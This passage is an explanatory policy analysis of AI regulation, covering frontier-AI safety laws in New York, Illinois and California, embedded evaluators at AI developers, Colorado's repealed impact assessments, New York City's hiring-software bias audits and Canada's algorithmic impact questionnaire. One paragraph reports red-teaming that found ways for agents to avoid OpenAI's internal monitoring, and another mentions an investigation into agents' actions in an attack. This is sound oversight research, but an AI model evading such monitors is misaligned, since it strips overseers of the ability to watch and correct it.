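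The final Act still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies this office as the Act's distinctive feature. Dedicated staff are more likely than an emergency agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes to notice that a framework has become weaker.

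Illinois requires an audit, which California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As in California, most duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

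An auditor under the Illinois law could have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have to decide whether the framework required the special safeguards, and would have a reason to ask OpenAI to clarify the wording before the next release. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the audit compares a developer with its own framework, so the auditor would have to pass the company with the 100-question quiz. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation. The developer also hires the auditor, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client.

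Together the three laws come close to a national standard, because the companies that train frontier models sell in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls them a de facto national framework. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards may have to change little to comply, which helps explain why these bills passed but also limits how much the laws can improve safety at the companies that were already doing the most.

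### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access, although no law required it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

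Evaluators with internal access can find problems that a published framework would not reveal. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

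Evaluators' rights to publish vary by company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A two-month delay would be harmless for a paper on methods, but a warning about a model due out in a week would then come too late to serve its purpose.

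The agreed scope of an investigation can matter even more than redactions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, according to Mission Local. Their report details what the agents did, but it can't establish what OpenAI knew and when, which is probably what a regulator would ask first.

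Anthropic and OpenAI have more control over their evaluators than a bank has over its examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit their questions or dismiss them, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, and no frontier law requires them to continue the arrangement. METR also works inside both companies, which lets it compare them but leaves much of the outside scrutiny to one small organisation.

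### AB 1 and the federal draft

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign independent safety auditors to work inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. These threats include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

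AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. The developer with the 100-question quiz could no longer rely on having followed its own rules, because an evaluator it hadn't chosen could report that the quiz was inadequate, and the Office could act on that. The state would need enough qualified evaluators, and many of the people qualified already work for the companies they would evaluate. Bonta is a sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, a companion bill on the computing used for frontier research.

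Congress could block many of these state efforts with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that has not been formally introduced. The draft would create a federal framework and, for three years after it passes, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek, it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. Parts of the three existing laws also look vulnerable. Bonta's suit against OpenAI might survive because it relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to every business and don't specifically regulate AI.

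Developers have a fair case for a single national law, because incident deadlines, audits and definitions that differ between states add work without necessarily adding safety. California has accepted the same argument within the state, where SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal draft would instead override state laws for a fixed period. If Congress passed it in early 2027, states couldn't enforce new rules on model development until 2030, even if the federal rules proved too weak.

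## Colorado's repeal of mandatory impact assessments

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered biased hiring software, which the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't. It was the first state law of its kind and would have required employers, lenders and landlords to assess their AI systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May but told legislators he had reservations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). The state repealed it two years later, before any company had to complete an assessment.

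### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results based on characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. Unequal results could therefore count as discrimination even if unintended, unlike under the Texas law.

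A deployer also needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment for its high-risk systems. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. For the hiring program, the employer would have had to cover:

- the program's purpose, intended uses and benefits, and the setting in which recruiters use it;
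- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, such as lower scores for women, and the steps taken against it;
- the kinds of data that go in and the scores that come out;
- any data the employer used to customise the program;
- the metrics used to evaluate it, and its known limitations;
- what the employer tells applicants about it;
- how the employer monitors the program and deals with problems.

The employer had to report its metrics, but the law did not require them to reach any particular level. An assessment that showed women being selected at two thirds the rate of men and described a plan to retest every quarter would have been complete. The employer had a separate duty to take reasonable care, which only the attorney general could enforce in court.

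The employer would have kept the assessment in its files unless the attorney general demanded it. On its website, the employer would have published only a summary of the systems it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the programme, assessment and website summary requirements if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied.

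### Protection in court

A company that met these duties got a "rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care. If the employer had a current assessment and the required notices, an attorney general suing over the gap between men and women would have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that managers had read the test result and ignored it. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a further defence if it followed recognised standards such as NIST's.

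The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) feared that the presumption would make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. The law largely addressed this concern by limiting the presumption to suits brought by the attorney general and leaving other legal claims untouched. EFF argued more persuasively that people should be able to sue under the law themselves, since no agency has the resources to pursue every violation.

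### Repeal before the first assessment

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group that included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The group published a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes.

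The federal government also opposed the law. In December 2025 an executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued to block Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit later that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups, and by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Neither objection was to impact assessments themselves, and a state could require an employer to measure selection rates without requiring it to equalise them.

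The court never ruled on these arguments. In late April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, HR Dive (2026) reported. Arnold & Porter explains that the judge did so because the legislature was likely to replace the law.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer protection law may override even the narrower law.

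### The two laws compared

Most of the rights people have under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) were already in the 2024 law. The bill keeps those rights in altered form and removes most of the rest of the 2024 law, including the requirement that companies do impact assessments.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
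| Risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | No |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
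| Correction of data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and tests for performance and discrimination | Uses, limits, training data, instructions and notice of updates |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |

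The new law weakens the explanation given to rejected job applicants. Under the 2024 law, an applicant would have learned the main reasons for the decision. Now the employer might tell her only that a program scored her application and that recruiters read the top fifth, unless the attorney general's rules require more.

Human review is better defined than before. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overrule the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the score. However, an employer that rejects 16,000 people a year could argue that reviewing each case on request isn't commercially reasonable.

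Developers no longer have to tell customers how they tested a system for discrimination, so a customer such as an employer would have to negotiate for that information. But the new law confirms that a developer can share liability when customers use its product as intended and unlawful discrimination results. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Complying with the new law is not a defence to a claim under another law.

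Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, but those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. The law covers hiring, lending, housing and insurance across the state, but for the 2026–27 budget year the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

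### The case against impact assessments

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues against Colorado's approach in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay written for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after the November 2024 election. He accepts that an assessment might suit a bank building a program to predict who will repay a loan, because the program does one thing, the bank's old data may reflect past discrimination, and the project is already slow and expensive. He considers a general-purpose model different because nobody can list its uses in advance.

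Ball imagines a dentist who asks such a model for help with invoices and routine forms. Within a minute the model has also planned a new way to run the office and used patient records to build a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11–14%. The dentist now needs an impact assessment, because the plan could affect what patients in protected groups pay. The assessment has to describe the intended uses, but the dentist can't know them before trying the model.

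He expects larger companies to respond by deciding centrally how staff may use AI, discouraging experiments and monitoring employees' computers. They would also keep outdated plans to avoid new paperwork. Fewer companies and customers would then benefit from the technology.

The dentist is a poor example for Colorado's law. Filling in invoices doesn't decide who gets treatment or at what price, so that use wouldn't have required an assessment. The pricing model probably would have, even in a small practice, because it used the practice's own data. But it predicts patients' spending and sets their prices, which makes it much like the bank's loan program, for which Ball thinks an assessment may be sensible. The law also let companies test a system before using it on real patients, so the dentist could have tried the model on last year's records first.

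Ball's argument is more convincing for a company whose 5,000 employees all use a chatbot. A manager who pastes in two CVs and asks which candidate is stronger may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. The company would have to assess a use it didn't know about, or restrict the chatbot so tightly that it lost much of its value.

Among other critics, the think tank TechFreedom (2025) warned that the law would require recurring paperwork without making consumers safer, and Reason Foundation complained in *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* that the law offered few specifics. An employer could have paid for an assessment every year without learning whether a selection ratio of 0.8 showed reasonable care. But the legislature could have fixed this by setting a clearer standard and keeping the assessments.

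Because the original law never took effect, nobody can measure what the assessments would have cost or prevented. Business groups still worry about costs under the new law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs for its draft rules, and asked for at least twelve months to prepare once the rules are final.

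### What individual rights can miss

Supporters of assessments reply that individual rights help only after a decision has gone against someone. EFF argues that assessments oblige companies to look for problems, when they might otherwise do nothing until an affected person complains. The US privacy, consumer and children's advocacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay add in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that without detailed disclosures, consumers must prove that a program was involved and how it affected the decision.

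In the trial with 2,000 applications, the program picked 160 of the 1,000 women and rejected 840. If the men and women were equally qualified, a fair program would have picked about 200 women, so about 40 of the 840 were rejected because of the bias. None of the 840 could tell from her rejection letter whether she was one of the 40. She could correct a wrong date in her employment history and ask a recruiter to look again, but the recruiter would see only her application. The rights to contest automated decisions in EU law have the same limitation. To find the bias, someone has to compare the results for all the applicants, and Colorado's new law doesn't require anyone to do that.

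Employers still have a reason to test for bias because discrimination law applies to them, but a bad result could become evidence against them. According to Arnold & Porter, Connecticut's 2026 law lets courts treat an employer's earlier tests for bias as a mitigating factor, which makes testing less risky.

Colorado legislators could have kept both assessments and rights, as Consumer Reports and other groups had urged. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, voted for the new law but said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people, according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

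EPIC and its partners have since asked the attorney general to require risk assessments in the new rules. Such a requirement would be hard to defend in court, because the attorney general may only implement and clarify the law, and the legislature deliberately removed assessments from it. Colorado's separate privacy act still requires assessments for certain kinds of profiling, but it generally doesn't protect job applicants, so the employer probably wouldn't have to assess the hiring program.

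EPIC also warns in *Risk Assessments* that assessments can become a box-checking exercise unless companies publish them, or at least a summary. The 2024 law required only a general summary of how a company managed discrimination risks, so its assessments could easily have become such an exercise.

### California's privacy regulations

California has kept risk assessments. Its privacy agency finished writing the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act in July 2025. According to EPIC, the assessments cover how a company processes and uses personal data and the benefits and risks of doing so, and can include questions specific to automated decisions.

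Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's new law with California's related rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027. California's rules cover only companies that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Ball's dentist would almost certainly be exempt. Colorado's law covers nonprofits as well as companies and has no such thresholds, so a small landlord could be exempt from California's rules but not from Colorado's. The dentist would probably be exempt from most of Colorado's law too, because it largely exempts health-care providers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

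California also defines automated decisions more narrowly than Colorado does. Its rules cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, meaning that nobody with the knowledge and authority to change the result has properly reviewed it. If recruiters studied every application, the rules would not cover the hiring program. In the example, they read only the top fifth, so the rules would cover the applicants whom the program rejects. Colorado's law covers the program either way because the program's scores affect who gets hired.

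Companies covered by California's rules must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The rules make an exception for hiring systems used only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the systems work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to use this exception has good reason to run the trial with 2,000 applications, and a gap between 16% and 24% would be difficult to explain.

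## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Unlike Colorado's new law, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a comparison of how a hiring program treats men and women, and it makes employers publish the results. It bans the use of certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

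### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
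- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

The employer in the running example rejects four fifths of applicants on the score alone, so the law would cover its program even though recruiters make the final choice. The law wouldn't cover a program that searches a database of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied for a job yet. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employment agencies located in the city must also comply.

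### What the employer has to do

The employer must make sure that an audit has taken place and is liable if it hasn't, even if it expected the developer to arrange it. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the developer or have a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or the developer can choose its own, as frontier developers can in Illinois. A member of the public warned in a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page in January 2023 that auditors also have economic interests and might favour large clients.

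Auditors normally have to use records of how the tool treated real applicants, which can come from several employers. If there aren't enough records, they can use test data and explain where it came from. They aren't allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex from a name.

The employer then publishes a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary lists the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. A rejected applicant in New York can look up figures that an employer in Colorado or the EU could usually keep private.

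Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to the ten-day notice period while DCWP was drafting the rule. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year and feared delays in hiring nurses. DCWP's guidance largely removes this problem by accepting a general notice on the employer's website, so the employer has to wait the ten days only once. But applicants may easily miss a notice that doesn't appear in the job advertisement.

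The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited program on 250 days could owe up to $374,000. Missing notices also count as separate violations.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

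Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the program passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

US employers have long compared such ratios with the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The program in the example falls short of 0.8 and would have had to pass ten more women to reach it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

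New York requires the calculation but sets no pass mark, whereas China sets pass marks in its safety tests for generative AI. According to DCWP's guidance, the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. An example in DCWP's rule is an imaginary program that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144.

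It might still break discrimination law, which DCWP doesn't enforce. DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and applicants can also sue. A published ratio of 0.33 would help their lawyers start building a case, which also gives employers a reason to avoid publishing.

### What the ratio misses

The ratio doesn't measure whether the program picks good candidates. A program that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.00 for every group if enough people applied.

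The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A program could have perfect ratios even if it marked down everyone who left school before 1990 or misread applications from some disabled people, the second risk in the employer's table. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median score of all applicants, regardless of the employer's cut-off. The hiring program would probably fall under this rule. In the trial with 2,000 applications, the ratio for the top fifth was 0.67. But if 510 of the 1,000 men and 490 of the 1,000 women scored above the median, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.96, even though its recruiters read only the top fifth. Gerchick and colleagues say that one of the audits'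 main weaknesses is that their metrics don't reflect how employers use the tools.

Pooling data from several employers can hide problems too. A bank may rely on an audit based mostly on applicants for warehouse jobs, as long as the bank has contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If the tool treats women fairly in warehouse applications but not in banking ones, the combined ratio could still look fine.

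Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In another example in DCWP's rule, an imaginary program selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The auditor leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If 22 of them were Black and the program had rejected all 22, the ratio would fall below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they accounted for missing applicants, many of the real tools could fail the four-fifths rule. The tools may still have passed, since the missing applicants might have done well.

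The law also doesn't require employers to compare a program with the hiring method it replaced, a gap that matters more to the law's critics in business. A commenter on the draft rule argued that recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and that nobody audits them. If an employer's recruiters had previously selected women at 0.60 times the rate of men, a program with a ratio of 0.75 would be an improvement, but the published summary would show only the 0.75. This is a reason to publish the previous method's ratio next to the program's where the employer has the records, not a reason to stop auditing programs.

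### When the groups are small

The same ratio can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many people applied. Suppose a small employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants, and the program passes 8 of the men and 6 of the women. The rates are again 0.40 and 0.30, so the ratio is again 0.75.

To see how far chance could have moved that figure, a statistician can calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

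**√(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/8 − 1/20) ≈ 0.44**

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.86, and e^0.86 is about 2.36. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.75 ÷ 2.36 to 0.75 × 2.36, or from about 0.32 to 1.77. The program might be heavily biased against women or against men. With 500 applicants of each sex, the interval is 0.63 to 0.89, which makes a real disadvantage for women likely but doesn't show whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

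An unbiased program would often fail the four-fifths rule with so few applicants. If every applicant had a 40% chance of passing, one sex or the other would have a ratio below 0.8 in about 55% of samples of 20 men and 20 women. This is a good argument against a simple pass mark of 0.8. A law could instead require a minimum sample, or fail a program only when the whole interval lies below 0.8.

New York does not require a minimum sample size or a confidence interval, so one person's score can change another group's result. In the "culture fit" example, one group consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. If the fourth had as well, the group's rate would have risen to 100% and the other groups would have been compared against it. The ratio for Hispanic men would then have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.75.

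Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule doesn't cover a group of 4 among 168 applicants, which is 2.4%. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, however, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the ratio.

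DCWP lets employers use test data when they have too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it hasn't defined the term. Cen and Alur make the broader point in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave out particular periods of data if they disclose this, so an employer could exclude a period with unfavourable results.

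### Few employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be breaking the law. Someone looking at the website can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The count therefore can't show that about 5% of employers obey the law.

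Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap may overstate the number of violations. Still, it seems unlikely that so few of these companies use a covered tool for a job in New York.

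The researchers also found no public register of audits. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. As a result, an applicant may be unable to tell whether a program has become fairer since last year.

The audits that employers published looked good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports collected by Wright's team contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Most hiring software may treat these groups similarly, or the published audits may look better than the rest would, because employers with poor results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

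### Employers decide whether they are covered

Researchers attribute the low number of audits in large part to the law's definition of a covered tool, because each employer decides whether its own software meets it. For example, an employer that gives equal weight to a program's score and a recruiter's rating could skip the audit, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. The law doesn't require the employer to record or disclose this reasoning.

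DCWP narrowed the definition during drafting. Its first draft, in September 2022, included tools that employers use to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The final version dropped "or modify", so a score that modifies a recruiter's conclusion without overruling it no longer counts under that part of the definition. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless" and blamed employers' wide discretion.

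There is a reasonable case for limiting which tools need an audit, since employers might otherwise need one for a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. But if the limit depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, an inspector has to find out how decisions were made inside the company, often in a recruiter's head. It would be much easier to check whether the employer uses a scoring program.

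### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company could account for several instances.

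DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, and only three reached the right place. Better call handling would help, but applicants have to know about the software to complain about it, and they are least likely to complain when employers neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit. DCWP also had particular trouble finding violations in those cases, the Comptroller noted in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

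DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who took over in early 2026 and used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

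The extra staff could compare large employers' job advertisements with the audits on their websites, and ask employers that haven't posted an audit what software they use. That would catch employers that had ignored the law, but it would work less well against an employer that claims to give the score and the recruiter's rating equal weight, because DCWP would have to investigate how recruiters really make decisions. DCWP also may not know whom to question, because employers that consider themselves exempt don't have to register, unlike providers that claim an exemption under the EU AI Act.

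## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A federal department therefore couldn't avoid assessing the hiring program by giving a recruiter's rating the same weight as the program's score, as a New York employer might. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, launched the directive in 2019 and has required compliance since April 2020. Before using a covered system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which determines how strict the safeguards must be.

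### Which systems need an assessment

The examples of covered systems in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include a tool that screens CVs and passes the best candidates to interview. Software that summarises a person's file for the officer deciding the case is also covered. So are systems that apply fixed rules without AI, if they replace someone's judgement. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, an age limit set by regulation, is not covered. Pilots are covered if their results affect real people.

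The directive applies to about 97 institutions, not including the Canada Revenue Agency. National security systems are exempt, though the guide encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 need an assessment only after a significant modification. Retraining usually doesn't count as one, so a department could repeatedly retrain an old hiring program without assessing it.

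A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to find out which safeguards it will need, and again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second result on a government website in English and French. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The latest revision of the directive dates from 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, it increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and strengthened testing and monitoring. A draft in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments test for accuracy as well as bias, record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system, and send a summary of their compliance to the Treasury Board's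 staff before launch. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

### How the answers become a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, up from 51 in an earlier version of the tool. Each answer earns points, and more points mean more risk:

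| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| The project and the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| The system | 9 | 17 |
| The algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Effects on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| The data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total (the raw score)** | **65** | **169** |

Another 41 questions cover safeguards ("mitigation" in the tool) and are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 62 of those points (80%), it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level: I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75%, and IV above 75%.

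Suppose a department's answers about the hiring program add up to about 95 points, or 56% of the maximum. That puts the program in level III, "high impact". The department has also earned 64 points for its safeguards, or 83%, so it can take the deduction:

**56% × 0.85 = 47.6%**

The program is now in level II, "moderate impact". The Government of Canada applied the same deduction in a published assessment of an AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases. Under an older version of the tool, the deduction lowered the assistant's raw score from 54 points to 46, and it also landed in level II.

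Adding up points, unlike multiplying likelihood by severity, can understate the risk of a system with severe effects. A system could get the worst possible answer to every question about its effects and the type of decision and still have only 60 of 169 points, or 36%. If it were technically simple and used little data, it could end up in level II, even though the directive describes level IV decisions as often irreversible. In practice, such a system would probably pick up points elsewhere, but it would need about 27 more to reach level III.

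### What changes with the level

Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must have a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias, though the directive sets no limit for acceptable bias. If the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside experts do so. The department must also tell people how they can challenge a decision.

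Other duties depend on the level. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these at the two extremes:

| Duty | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least two experts, with the review or a summary published |
| Human involvement | None required | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | One given to the person with any refusal of a benefit or service |
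| Notice | None | Notice in every service channel, plus public documentation of the system |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval | None | The Treasury Board |

Peer review starts at level II with one expert, who can be a public official, an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation or a paid contractor. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

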